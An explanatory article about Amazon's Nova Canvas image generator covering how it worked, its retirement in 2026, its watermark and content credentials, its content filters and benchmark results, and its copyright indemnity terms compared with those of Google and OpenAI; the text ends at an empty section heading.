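# Amazon Nova Canvas: an image generator with watermarks, content filters and legal indemnity

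## What Nova Canvas was and how it made images

Amazon Nova Canvas was an image generation model that Amazon sold to businesses from 3 December 2024 until 30 September 2026. A customer sent a written description, sometimes with a reference picture, and received a new image. Customers used the model through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers AI models from Amazon and other companies. AWS ran the hardware and charged per image. Along with the images, Amazon advertised three safeguards: an invisible watermark, content filters, and an indemnity against some copyright claims.

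AWS described the intended uses of Nova Canvas in a service card, its public document on a model's purpose, limits and test results. The card, *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), lists advertising, branding, product design, book illustration, home design, fashion mock-ups and social media. In its example of an advertising campaign, a marketing team starts with good stock photographs of a product, uses Canvas to show the product in different settings, then retouches and publishes the results. AWS ranked images that misrepresent the product as the most damaging problem in such a campaign, ahead of wasted attempts and harmful content.

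At launch, an image cost $0.04 at sizes up to 1024 × 1024 pixels and up to $0.08 at sizes up to 2048 × 2048. Those figures come from *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 cost $0.04 to $0.12 per image at the time. Quality also affected Nova Canvas's price. *What Is Amazon Nova Canvas?*, a guide by the software vendor MindStudio, lists $0.06 for an image at the "premium" quality setting, so the $0.08 price was probably for images with both the larger size and the better quality.

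### From prompt to picture

Nova Canvas was a latent diffusion model. To train such a model, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Subtracting the prediction leaves a cleaner picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats this step many times. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of the image. A 2048 × 2048 picture has about 4.2 million pixels, each with three colour values, and repeatedly removing noise from that many numbers would be slow and take a lot of computing power.

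The sample request on the *Nova Canvas* page of AWS's Bedrock manual is for a photograph of a cup of coffee. A filter checked the prompt first, and a rejected prompt produced no image. Amazon's technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), describes the next steps. A text encoder split the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed them to the diffusion model as a guiding signal. The system filled the compressed space with random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The diffusion model then removed noise step by step, guided by the text, until a clean compressed image of a coffee cup remained. A decoder turned this compressed image into pixels. The decoder is one half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks whose other half compresses pictures. A second filter checked the finished picture before the customer received it.

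In the service card, AWS described the process slightly differently. It wrote that the system turned the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and looked for nearby vectors in a space shared by texts and images, where a caption lies close to the pictures it fits. The image vectors it found then guided the denoising. The technical report describes no such lookup. The two may be loose accounts of the same process, but *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* noted that Amazon disclosed neither the number of parameters nor the details of construction for the whole Nova range, so an outsider cannot tell which account is more accurate.

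Developers could steer the process in several ways, including by setting the seed, the number that fixed the starting noise. The same seed, prompt and settings produced the same picture, so a designer could change one word of the prompt and see the effect. The default seed was 12, so a program that never set it would get the same image every time for the same prompt. The sample code in AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models*, written for the video generator Nova Reel, avoids this by drawing a random seed on each run.

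How closely the image followed the text depended on the guidance scale, in full the classifier-free guidance (CFG) scale. At each denoising step, a model with this feature predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. In the standard form of the method, with $s$ for the scale:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

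At $s = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values make the image follow the text more closely, but usually make images less varied and natural. Canvas accepted values from 1.1 to 10, with a default of 6.5.

The negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, fits into the same formula. In most diffusion systems it replaces the blank text in the "without" prediction, so each step moves away from what the negative prompt describes. The user therefore names the unwanted things directly. To remove stray lettering, AWS suggested entering words like "text". An entry such as "no text" would muddle the instruction.

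AWS's *Request and response structure for image generation* also lists eight preset styles that a request could name, including photorealism, flat vector illustration and midcentury retro. The image could have any aspect ratio between 1:4 and 4:1.

### Editing tools and stated limits

Many of the features Canvas offered advertisers were for editing pictures. Inpainting replaced or removed part of a picture. The user supplied the picture, a text instruction and a mask marking the area to change. The mask could be an image file or a phrase describing the area. If it followed an object's outline, the edit stayed inside that outline, but if it was a rough box, the model looked for the main object in the box and used that object's contours. In outpainting, the mask marked the part to keep, and the model painted a new background around it or extended the picture beyond its borders. Canvas could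 also remove backgrounds automatically. Users could set the palette with a list of colour codes, or supply a reference picture whose layout the new image should follow.

Virtual try-on was inpainting guided by a photograph instead of a written instruction. A shop could upload a picture of a person and a picture of a dress, and Canvas put the dress on the person. It could also place furniture in a room. AWS promised that clothes would drape plausibly but not that they would fit correctly, and warned that layering a coat over other clothes might change the clothes underneath. With furniture, the model sometimes had to turn the product to a new angle and could add made-up details to sides the photograph did not show. It also could not determine a product's real dimensions. These are serious limitations for a retailer, since AWS itself put misrepresentation of the product at the top of its list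 of errors.

For every request, the prompt had to be in English, and the prompt and negative prompt together could not exceed 1,024 characters. In its card for the model, AWS told users not to expect coherent text inside an image, but it also reported acceptable results for short strings such as a sign reading "Hola mundo!". Faces and bodies could come out wrong, and AWS named noses, fingers and toes as problem areas. It attributed these errors to the diffusion method, in which a model learns from pictures and captions and has no explicit representation of the parts of a body. The model also lacked three-dimensional models of objects and the physics of light, so shadows and angles could be inconsistent. A short prompt left the model to fill in the rest, so "a red sports car" might produce a close-up of a wheel.

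AWS advised customers to test the model on their particular use, with several human judgements for each prompt, before trusting any general score.

### What Amazon disclosed about the training data

Amazon published one sentence on the origin of the training pictures. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, the sources included "licensed data, proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate", and the service card repeats the list almost word for word. The sentence does not identify any dataset or licensor, or give the number of images or the share from each category. The "proprietary data" may or may not include product photographs from Amazon's own shopping site. The "publicly available" pictures may still have been under copyright.

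The technical report uses the same list for Amazon's text models, so the wording was not specific to images. A buyer worried about copyright could learn almost nothing from it about whether Canvas had trained on a given artist's work. AWS wrote that it designed the model to create novel images and not to imitate existing works, but that describes only what AWS intended.

Amazon disclosed a little more about the training procedure. Its engineers filtered the data, removed duplicates and enriched the rest, then pretrained the model broadly and fine-tuned it on selected examples.

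### Launch, additions and retirement

When Bedrock opened in April 2023, it generated images with Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, and Amazon's own Titan models handled only text. Amazon added Titan Image Generator, Canvas's predecessor, in November 2023 and a second version in August 2024. Canvas followed within four months as part of the new Nova family, and at first ran only in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia.

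AWS expanded Nova Canvas quickly in its first year. AWS's *Amazon Nova Creative Models now available in Asia Pacific* (2025) announced its availability in the Tokyo region on 28 February 2025, and AWS's *Amazon Nova Creative Models now available in Europe* (2025) added Dublin on 11 March. From 7 April, customers could fine-tune Canvas, or train it further on their own images so that it learned a brand's look, but only in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas now supports fine-tuning* (2025). AWS added virtual try-on in July.

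On 30 March 2026 AWS moved Canvas to "legacy" status and set 30 September as its end date. Under the terms in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, new customers could not start using the model, existing customers risked losing access if they stopped using it, and nobody could begin a new fine-tuning job. Six months is the shortest legacy period AWS allows. The second Titan Image Generator had become legacy on 30 December 2025 and ended on 30 June 2026. A Titan customer who wanted to move to Canvas therefore presumably had three months to do so, and would then have had to move again.

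The shutdown went ahead, and by November 2026 AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed Canvas among the models past their end date. AWS had removed these models from all three regions, and requests to them failed. The rules allow one exception, for customers who have a private arrangement with the provider.

Neither lifecycle page gives a reason for retiring Canvas. AWS says there that providers mostly retire a model once newer versions exist, but Canvas never had a newer version. The circulating explanation comes from the press. On 28 July 2026 Business Insider reported, citing employees, that Amazon was keeping Canvas, Reel and two other Nova models in "keep the lights on" mode, with maintenance but little development, while it concentrated on one large new model. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relayed the report but separated it from the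 official dates. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models to bet* added that Nova models had proved expensive to run for the value they returned, and that Peter DeSantis, who took over Amazon's AI work in December 2025, had moved people and computing power to fewer projects. It also carried a reply from an Amazon spokesperson, who denied that the company was retreating, said that models were still among its top priorities, and described the changes as routine adjustments to customer needs.

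The account is plausible because DeSantis's reorganisation came before the March notice and all but one of the models in the report also had an official end date. But both articles rely on Business Insider, and the report appeared four months after AWS scheduled the shutdown, so it is better evidence of Amazon's priorities in July than of a decision about Canvas in March.

The exception was Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon introduced in December 2025. It accepted text, images, video and speech and could return both text and images, so it looked like the natural successor to Canvas. It began as a preview for customers of Nova Forge, Amazon's service for building custom models. The Next Web counted it among the models Amazon was deprecating, but eWeek noted that Amazon had published no end date for Omni and that reducing development is different from shutting a model down. The November lifecycle list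 still had no entry for Omni, though it may leave out previews.

Amazon introduced the large new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 at AWS's annual re:Invent conference. Amazon (2026) presented it as a model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and said that anyone can download its weights. Jason Anderson, an analyst interviewed in Fortune's *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. AWS still used the Nova name, and its 13 October news roundup featured Nova 2.5 Sonic, a speech model. But the launches in Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) include no image generator. Former Canvas customers who wanted to stay on Bedrock could choose other companies' models, but AWS had made clear that it would not move their applications for them.

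## The invisible watermark and the content credentials

The images that customers made with Canvas outlasted the model, and Amazon marked the origin of each one in two ways. It added an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect, and content credentials, which are a signed record inside the image file of how the image was made.

A provider has good reason to use both a watermark and content credentials. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the signed credentials, so only the watermark remains in the copy. But a watermark holds very little information, only Amazon's software could read this one, and the result is a probability. The credentials can hold more detail, and anyone with a suitable reader program can check them and get a definite answer.

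Amazon also had a political reason to watermark its images. In July 2023 it made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, and Vasi Philomin, an AWS vice president, told The Verge that watermarking was one of them, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*.

### How a watermark gets into an image

*COPYRIGHTMETER* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of copyright protections for image generators, describes a watermarking scheme with an embedding function that hides a message in an image and an extraction function that reads it back. The message is usually a string of bits (ones and zeros), and the detector counts how many extracted bits match the original. Some schemes carry no message, and their detectors only test whether a certain pattern is present.

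Engineers can add a watermark to a finished picture or build it into the generation process. For finished pictures, a common design trains two neural networks together, one that changes the pixels slightly to hide a message and one that tries to recover it. During training, engineers crop, rotate or compress the picture between the two steps so that the networks learn to hide messages that survive these changes. In a latent diffusion model, engineers can instead adjust the decoder so that every picture it produces already contains the message. Stable Signature, one of the methods in Xu and colleagues' comparison, works this way.

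Amazon did not publish its watermarking scheme or the length of the message the watermark carries. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, it wrote only that it added the watermark during the generation process. This is consistent with either an adjusted decoder or a separate step just before Bedrock returned the image.

### How many matching bits are enough

Any detector of this type needs a threshold. Suppose, purely as an example, that the hidden message has 40 bits. If the detector tries to extract a message from an unmarked image, the result amounts to 40 coin tosses, and about 20 bits will match by chance. A freshly watermarked image should match on all 40, but later edits may damage some of them. The designer has to choose a number of matches, $t$, at which the detector reports a watermark. The chance that an unmarked image reaches it is:

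$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{1}{2^{40}} \sum_{k=t}^{40} \binom{40}{k}$$

The sum counts the 40-bit strings that agree with the message in at least $t$ places, and $2^{40}$ is the number of possible strings. The chance of a false alarm is 7.7% at $t = 25$ and 4.0% at $t = 26$, so 26 is the lowest threshold that keeps it under 5%.

That might be good enough for an editor with one suspicious picture and other evidence to go on. It would be useless for a platform that scans ten million pictures a day, because the detector would wrongly flag about 400,000 of them. If the model had made 10,000 of those pictures and the detector caught every one, only about one flag in 41 would be correct. At a threshold of 35, the platform would get about seven false flags a day.

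The drawback of the strict threshold is that it tolerates only five damaged bits. The table shows what happens when an edit gives each bit of a watermarked image a 20% chance of flipping.

| Matching bits required (of 40) | False alarms per 10 million unmarked images | Edited watermarked images that the detector still catches |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | about 403,000 | 99% |
| 30 | about 11,000 | 84% |
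| 35 | about 7 | 16% |

A longer message eases the trade-off. With 100 bits and a threshold of 75, false alarms fall to about one in 3.5 million, and the watermark is still detectable after losing a quarter of its bits instead of an eighth. But the designer must hide more information in the same picture without visible damage. The arithmetic also assumes that bits from unmarked images behave like fair coin tosses. An extractor may favour certain bit values on ordinary pictures, so a careful designer would also measure false alarms on a large collection of them. Amazon published no false-alarm rate for Canvas's watermark.

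### Amazon's detector and who could use it

On 23 April 2024, AWS made a detector available for the watermark of Titan Image Generator, Canvas's predecessor (AWS, 2024). Users could upload a picture in Bedrock's web console or send it from their own software through an API. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, Antje Barth of AWS tried the API on two pictures. It returned "generated" with high confidence for a Titan image of a green iguana, and "not generated" for an image of a meerkat from Stable Diffusion XL, another company's model.

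AI models generated both animal images. A negative result meant only that the detector had not found Titan's watermark, so a user who took it as proof of a real photograph would have been wrong about the meerkat.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, lists four possible answers from Titan's detector: no watermark, or a watermark with low, medium or high confidence. These levels are easy to derive from a count of matching bits. In the 40-bit example, a designer could call 26 matches low confidence and 35 high. Amazon later presented a confidence score, instead of a plain yes or no, as an improvement in Nova. Titan's detector already had confidence levels, so the new part was presumably what the score measured. Amazon wrote that it reflected how much someone had edited the image, even with other companies' tools.

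When Canvas launched in December 2024, Amazon promised an API "soon after launch" that would let anyone detect the watermark. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, a page of the Bedrock manual, describes a detector for images from both Titan and Canvas. The page labels both the console tool and the API a public preview, although AWS had called the console tool generally available in April 2024.

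The API was awkward to use. AWS left the detection functions out of the latest versions of its software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to call its services. It advised programmers to set up a separate environment and replace the latest kit there with a version that had the functions. In May 2026, AWS's *Actions*, the list of Bedrock's API operations, had no entry for watermark detection, so a developer who relied on it would not have known the API existed. The console was simpler, since a user only had to choose a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 MB, press "Analyze" and read the verdict under the picture. Amazon had said that the new system would also cover video, but the instructions deal only with images.

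Both routes went through AWS, so only people with an AWS account could use them. That suited the users AWS had in mind for Titan's detector, such as news organisations and fraud teams, but was little help to someone wondering where a picture on social media came from.

Detection also ran only in Northern Virginia and Oregon, so customers who generated images in the Dublin or Tokyo region had to send them to the United States to check them.

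### How well the watermark held up

Amazon wrote that it had strengthened the watermark against rotation, resizing, colour inversion and flipping. Rotating, resizing or flipping a picture moves the hidden pattern away from where the detector expects it, and inverting the colours turns light areas dark, which can reverse the signal. Amazon gave no detection rates for any of these edits and did not say how strong an edit the watermark could withstand, such as whether it could survive a rotation of forty-five degrees or only two.

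Amazon's public statements also varied in confidence. When AWS previewed Titan in 2023, Philomin said nobody could crop or compress its watermark out of an image. At the launch of Canvas, according to TVBEurope's *Amazon takes on OpenAI with new AI video generation capabilities*, Amazon said watermarking made it possible "to always" trace an image's source. In the manual, AWS calls detection highly accurate but warns that results may be less accurate for modified images. The warning deserves more weight than the promises, since a company has little reason to understate its own product. The word "source" also overstates the result in Barth's example, where a successful detection identified the model but gave no information about the person who had used it.

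Research on other watermarks also gives reason for caution. Xu and colleagues ran 16 attacks against 17 published protections and judged 16 of the protections not resilient, including at least five of the six watermarks tested. The attacks on watermarks included everyday edits such as rotating, cropping and blurring a picture. Amazon's watermark was not tested.

Watermark detection can also produce false positives. HiddenLayer got Titan's detector to accept images that the model had not made, which could let someone pass off a real photograph as AI-generated. AWS responded by changing how it applied the watermark.

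HiddenLayer tested Titan's watermark, not Canvas's, and it is unclear how far the result applies to Canvas. The two watermarks may be closely related, since AWS offered one detection tool for both models and refers readers of its Canvas service card to the Titan announcement for more information on the watermark. But Amazon described the Nova detection system as new and its watermark as more robust. The single tool could also have had a separate detector for each model, because users of Titan's API had to name the model whose watermark they were looking for. The Titan result is therefore a reason to treat a positive reading for Canvas with some caution, but it does not show that the same forgery would have worked.

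### What the content credentials recorded

Content credentials follow a public format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body with members from several industries. Amazon began adding them to Titan's images on 20 September 2024, at no extra charge, as it announced in AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). It applied the same format to Canvas. The record for a Canvas image contained three facts:

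- the model that generated the image
- the platform on which the model ran
- the type of task, such as generating a picture from text or editing an existing one

The task type matters because Canvas could either generate a whole scene or edit a real photograph, for example by changing a dress, and a viewer may want to know which it did. AWS's list of fields does not include the prompt or the customer's name, so the record could show that a picture came from Canvas but not who requested it or what they asked for.

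In the C2PA format, the software that creates an image writes these facts into a record, along with a hash of the image, a short code that changes if the image data changes. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. To check the file, a reader program computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and tests the signature with the signer's public certificate. If someone has altered the picture or the record, one of these checks fails. Google Cloud, which documents the same format for its own customers, calls such records "tamper-evident", meaning that they reveal changes to the file but don't prevent them.

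Checking the signature involves no threshold, because guessing a valid one without the key is practically impossible. A user could check an image without an AWS account by dragging the file into Verify, a public website. A valid signature proves only that the holder of the key signed the record, and is not evidence that the scene in the picture is real.

Content credentials are easily removed, even by accident. In its manual page on Titan, AWS says that Verify should identify one of the model's images "unless the metadata has been removed". A screenshot contains no credentials, and neither does a copy from a website that re-saves uploaded pictures without their attached data. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture is a photograph.

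Ordinary commercial use could have the same effect. In AWS's example of an advertising campaign, the marketing team retouches the Canvas picture before publishing it. An editing program that supports content credentials can add its changes to the record and sign the new version. A program without that support may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture. An advertisement could therefore lose its credentials before publication even if everyone involved followed Amazon's recommended workflow.

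### Checking an image after the shutdown

The end of Canvas affected the two marks differently. Checking credentials never involved the model, so anyone who has an original file with its credentials intact can still read them with any program that supports the C2PA format.

The watermark is only useful while AWS runs a detector for it. Detection is separate from generation, so AWS could have kept the detector running after retiring Canvas, but it is unclear whether it did. AWS had described the detection API as a preview that was subject to change, so archives and newsrooms had little assurance that they could use it to check pictures years later. Outsiders cannot readily build a replacement because Amazon kept the scheme secret. If AWS has switched the detector off, a Canvas image that has lost its credentials still contains the watermark, but the public has no official way to read it.

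## The content filters and the copyright indemnity

Amazon's other two safeguards dealt with what a picture contained. Content filters blocked harmful requests and images. Under the indemnity, Amazon promised to bear the cost if someone sued a customer for infringing intellectual property. A customer who interfered with the filters lost the indemnity.

### How a request passed through the filters

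According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, the first filter checked the prompt for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get around the model's safety training. AWS gives "the president at a KKK rally" as an example of a prompt that would return an error message. The second filter checked the finished image, which was useful because an innocent prompt can still produce a harmful picture when the model fills in details the user left out.

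The filters were separate from the image model, so Amazon could respond to a newly discovered problem without retraining Canvas. Customers could add restrictions, for example with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filtering tool, but they could not configure Amazon's filters or switch them off. This prevented a careless developer from offering the public an unfiltered Canvas, but it also prevented a publisher illustrating a history of war from relaxing the rules.

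AWS wrote that it had safeguards to "deter" images of public figures, as a precaution against disinformation, but it published no success rate for them. Canvas could also edit photographs of real people, and AWS made customers who used it this way responsible for complying with laws on biometric privacy and digital replicas.

Bedrock separately checked the pictures that users uploaded for child abuse material. It compared a short code computed from each picture with the codes of known abuse images, or used a classifier to recognise such material. If it found apparent abuse, it blocked the request, and AWS could report the incident to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Customers agreed to such reports in the Service Terms, which AWS (2026) updated on 11 May. Detection was fully automated, and no AWS employee looked at prompts or images.

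### Amazon's own test results

In the service card, AWS reported that the filters blocked 98.8% of about 3,000 prompts asking for violence, nudity, hate and similar content. They blocked 98.1% of another set of about 3,000 toxic prompts, with subcategories such as gore and self-harm. AWS also reported that Canvas blocked 97.3% of the "observed bias", meaning images that stereotype or demean people, in material collected from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. AWS did not give the size of this last set.

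Harmless prompts passed 98.1% of the time. AWS got the same result on words and short phrases from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and on an internal list of common nouns and phrases.

With 3,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error around the 98.8% figure is only about 0.4 percentage points. The greater uncertainty is whether the prompts resembled what real users typed. AWS kept its harmful prompts private, so outsiders cannot check this, judge how difficult the prompts were, or run a competitor's model on them. A private set is still useful for checking whether a new version is worse than the last, and outsiders cannot tune an attack to it. Amazon also wrote that when its tests of the Nova models exposed a weakness, engineers collected similar examples for later training. This is sensible, but the final score may partly reflect training on material similar to the test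 prompts.

The harmless prompts were probably too easy. A two-word phrase contains little that could trigger a filter, while a real prompt for Canvas could be up to 1,024 characters long and describe swimwear, a kitchen knife or a glass of wine.

Amazon acknowledged in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* that fixed test sets only measure how models respond to requests that state their purpose plainly. It relied on red teaming to test disguised requests. Its staff identified more than 300 techniques, and ActiveFence, a content moderation company, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts. Amazon described this work for the Nova family as a whole and gave no resulting scores for Canvas.

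### Why most blocks could be mistakes

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful. This share is invented, since Amazon published no figure for real traffic. The filters would stop about 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 1.9%, or about 188, of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two in three of the roughly 287 blocked requests would be harmless, even though both of Amazon's percentages look excellent.

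For any harmful share $p$, the proportion of blocks that are mistakes is:

$$\frac{0.019\,(1-p)}{0.019\,(1-p) + 0.988\,p}$$

The share of blocked requests that are harmless falls to 15% if one request in ten is harmful, and rises to 95% if one in a thousand is. It is half when about 1.9% of requests are harmful, and a company whose only users are its own marketing staff would presumably be well below that level. The filters would block about one in fifty of its requests, which staff could usually reword. Most of the blocked requests would be harmless, so an error message would be weak evidence that an employee had tried to do something wrong.

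### What an outside benchmark found

In March 2025, *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) tested Canvas and seven other image models. The researchers wrote ten harmful prompts for each of 36 risk categories, then made two more versions of each, one that looked innocent and an adversarial one meant to pass a safety filter, for a total of 1,080 prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each picture contained explicit harmful content of the relevant kind. Amazon was one of several funders.

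The table gives the share of prompts that led to a harmful picture, so lower is better. The last column shows how many prompts produced any picture.

| Model | Plain requests | Reworded requests | Adversarial requests | Average | Prompts that produced a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 39% |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.186 | 0.138 | 73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.244 | 0.147 | 78% |
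| DeepFloyd-IF | 0.239 | 0.081 | 0.297 | 0.206 | 99.7% |
| Openjourney | 0.244 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.215 | 97% |
| Dreamlike | 0.281 | 0.125 | 0.297 | 0.234 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.322 | 0.147 | 0.306 | 0.258 | 100% |
| Flux | 0.419 | 0.183 | 0.317 | 0.306 | 100% |

Canvas had the lowest average, but it produced just 23 fewer harmful pictures than DALL·E 3 in 1,080 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance.

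Both rates are shares of all prompts sent, according to the formula in the paper's appendix, although the main text describes the harmful-content rate as a share of "generated responses", which could exclude blocked prompts. Canvas therefore returned about 419 pictures, and GPT-4o classified 126 of them (30%) as harmful, compared with 19% for DALL·E 3. Canvas did well because it refused most requests. The pictures it did return were more likely to be harmful than DALL·E 3's, so the filter on finished images seems to have been the weaker of the two.

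Canvas blocked 84% of plain requests, well below the 98.8% that AWS reported. Both figures can be right, because the benchmark's categories include alcohol, gambling, flags and company logos. Amazon may never have meant to block all of these, and some customers, such as breweries, would not want alcohol blocked.

Canvas did worse on reworded requests than on plain ones, while the other seven models all did better, which suggests that its filters relied heavily on how a prompt was phrased. It produced a picture for about two-thirds of the reworded prompts, and its score of 0.153 was worse than every model's except Flux's, though Stable Diffusion XL did better by only two pictures in 360. A low score can also mean that a model misunderstood a complicated request and drew something harmless. DeepFloyd-IF, for example, scored 0.081 without blocking any of the reworded prompts.

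The adversarial score may overstate how well Canvas resists such prompts. The researchers developed the prompts against DALL·E 2's filter and left about 60% of them unchanged because those already passed it. Prompts written to get past Canvas's own filters might have succeeded more often.

### Gender balance and other fairness results

AWS reported that when a prompt for a retail picture required a face but did not mention gender, Canvas drew women 52% of the time and men 48%. It also reported a gender disparity below 5% for each of 14 occupations, including judge, teacher and chief executive.

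Xu, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic face classifier to measure gender balance as the share of men minus the share of women. Canvas scored −0.138 for occupations, or about 43% men and 57% women. It generated more women than men in all eight settings they tested, including education, hiring and loans. Both tests found a tilt towards women, but the outside test's average gap of almost 14 points would be impossible if the gap were under five points in every occupation. The two tests must therefore have differed in their occupations, prompts or classifiers.

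AWS published no figures for race or age, where the imbalances were greater. The benchmark's scores for occupations imply about 56% white faces, 21% Asian, 13% Black and 11% Indian, the only four groups its classifier distinguished. About 80% of the people looked young. The right proportions are hard to determine, and AWS recommended stating the desired attributes in the prompt. Canvas ranked third best of the eight models on social stereotypes and fifth on decisions such as hiring.

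Canvas came last in a test of historical accuracy. The researchers asked for pictures of 46 groups whose members were all of one race or gender, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. About 64% of Canvas's pictures did not match the historical group, compared with 45% for DALL·E 3, the best model. AWS had designed Canvas to produce diverse people when a prompt gave no guidance, and it warned that the model lacked information about, for example, the demographics of the French Foreign Legion in the 1960s, so a textbook publisher would have had to describe the people in detail.

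### What the indemnity covered

*MMDT* also hints at copyright risk. The researchers gave each of the eight models captions that mention people, taken from about 1,000 public web images, and measured how closely the results resembled the originals. Canvas scored highest, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical. The measure compares what two pictures show, not their pixels, so a model that follows captions well will also score highly. Amazon has not said whether the original images were in its training data. The result does not show that Canvas copied anything, but it helps explain why a business would want protection.

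The indemnity is in section 50.10 of the Service Terms. In the version of 11 May 2026, AWS promised to defend a customer and its employees, officers and directors against claims that an image from Canvas infringed someone's intellectual property, and to pay any final judgment or settlement. The service card called the indemnity "uncapped", meaning that the liability limits elsewhere in the customer's contract do not apply to it. The section does not cover other losses, such as a cancelled campaign or reprinted packaging, and it is the customer's only remedy under the contract for this kind of claim.

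According to the service card, AWS's standard indemnity for its services covers training data. A customer would rely on it if a photographer sued because Amazon had trained Canvas on her photograph. Section 50.10 would apply if she sued because a Canvas image resembled the photograph. AWS used the word "uncapped" only for claims about images, so the standard indemnity may have a limit. The training-data promise was valuable because Amazon disclosed too little about its sources for customers to assess the risk themselves.

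The indemnity for images applied only to generally available features of the models AWS listed. AWS offered previews "as is" and limited its liability for them to what the customer had paid for the preview in the previous 12 months.

### Exclusions and conditions

AWS would not pay if any of the following applied:

- The customer's own inputs infringed someone's rights.
- The customer interfered with filters, failed to enable available filters or tools, or ignored instructions.
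- The customer's use of the model breached the contract.
- The customer had fine-tuned or modified the model, and the infringement would not otherwise have happened.
- The claim arose after the customer had received notice to stop using the image.
- The customer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the image might infringe.
- The claim concerned trademarks or related rights.

The trademark exclusion would matter most to advertisers. If Canvas drew a shoe with something like a famous logo, the brand's owner would probably sue over the trademark, and AWS would not pay. The exclusion for inputs could affect virtual try-on. If a shop had no right to use its photograph of a dress, the indemnity would not protect the shop.

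The exclusion for breach of contract may cover accidental breaches. Section 50.12.6 forbids customers to remove or alter the watermark or the content credentials, so a marketing team whose retouching software dropped the credentials might have broken this rule unintentionally. It is unclear whether AWS would refuse a claim for that reason.

A customer also had to notify AWS promptly in writing, let AWS control the defence, cooperate at AWS's expense, and provide enough records to show that it qualified. AWS needed the customer's consent to settle, but the customer could not withhold it unreasonably. Bedrock did not keep prompts or images, so a customer that had not stored them itself might lack the records to show how it had made a disputed picture.

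### Fine-tuned models and images made before the shutdown

AWS's indemnity would still cover an image from a fine-tuned model unless the fine-tuning had caused the infringement. That could be difficult to establish. One way would be to give the original model the same prompt and seed and see whether it produced a similar image, but customers have been unable to do this since the shutdown.

It is also unclear whether AWS still protects older images after the shutdown. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a version dated 20 August 2026 that still listed Canvas and Titan Image Generator. AWS had already retired Titan's second version, so it did not remove a model from the list as soon as it retired it. Section 50.10, as it stood in May, covers output "generated by" a listed service and sets no expiry date, which favours the customer. But it does not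 specify what happens to existing images if AWS later removes their model from the list. A customer still using Canvas images would be wise to keep a copy of the terms that applied when it made them.

Customers may also have expected more warning of the shutdown. In its customer agreement, AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a service. Canvas customers got six months, so AWS presumably did not consider a single Bedrock model a material functionality.

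### How rivals' promises compared

Google announced its indemnity in October 2023. In its announcement, Google Cloud described cover for claims about both output and training data, and according to Insurance Journal (2023), Google believed it was the first company to offer both. Google Cloud's (2026) list of covered services, dated 22 April 2026, includes the image model Imagen and, like Amazon's, is limited to generally available versions. Google's contract wording, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, also requires the customer to have paid for the service, which excludes free trials.

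OpenAI covers its business customers against claims over output. Its *Service Terms* exclude infringement that the customer should have noticed, and ConductAtlas summarises the other exclusions.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's knowledge | No cover if the customer knew or should have known of the risk | No cover for intentional infringement | No cover if the customer knew or should have known |
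| Trademark claims | Excluded | Excluded if the customer used the output in trade | Excluded |
| Customer's changes | No cover if customising the model caused the infringement | No cover if the customer lacked rights to the tuning data | Excludes modification or combination with other companies' products |

As Insurance Journal reported it, Google's rule on knowledge is the most generous, since a careless customer could still be covered. OpenAI's exclusion for modifications could be a problem for an advertising team that retouches pictures in another company's software. Google seems to have become more generous on fine-tuning. The NZ Herald reported earlier that Google did not cover fine-tuned models at all, while Microsoft did and Amazon had the same rule for Titan that it later applied to Canvas. None of the three companies in the table would protect an advertiser from the typical trademark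 dispute.

Neither AWS's documents nor the press coverage of these indemnities mentions a claim against a Canvas customer or a payment under section 50.10. Companies often settle such disputes privately, so claims or payments may have gone unreported. No public example shows how strictly AWS applies its exclusions. Copyright owners may still bring claims over Canvas images that remain in use.

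## How its images compared with those of rival models

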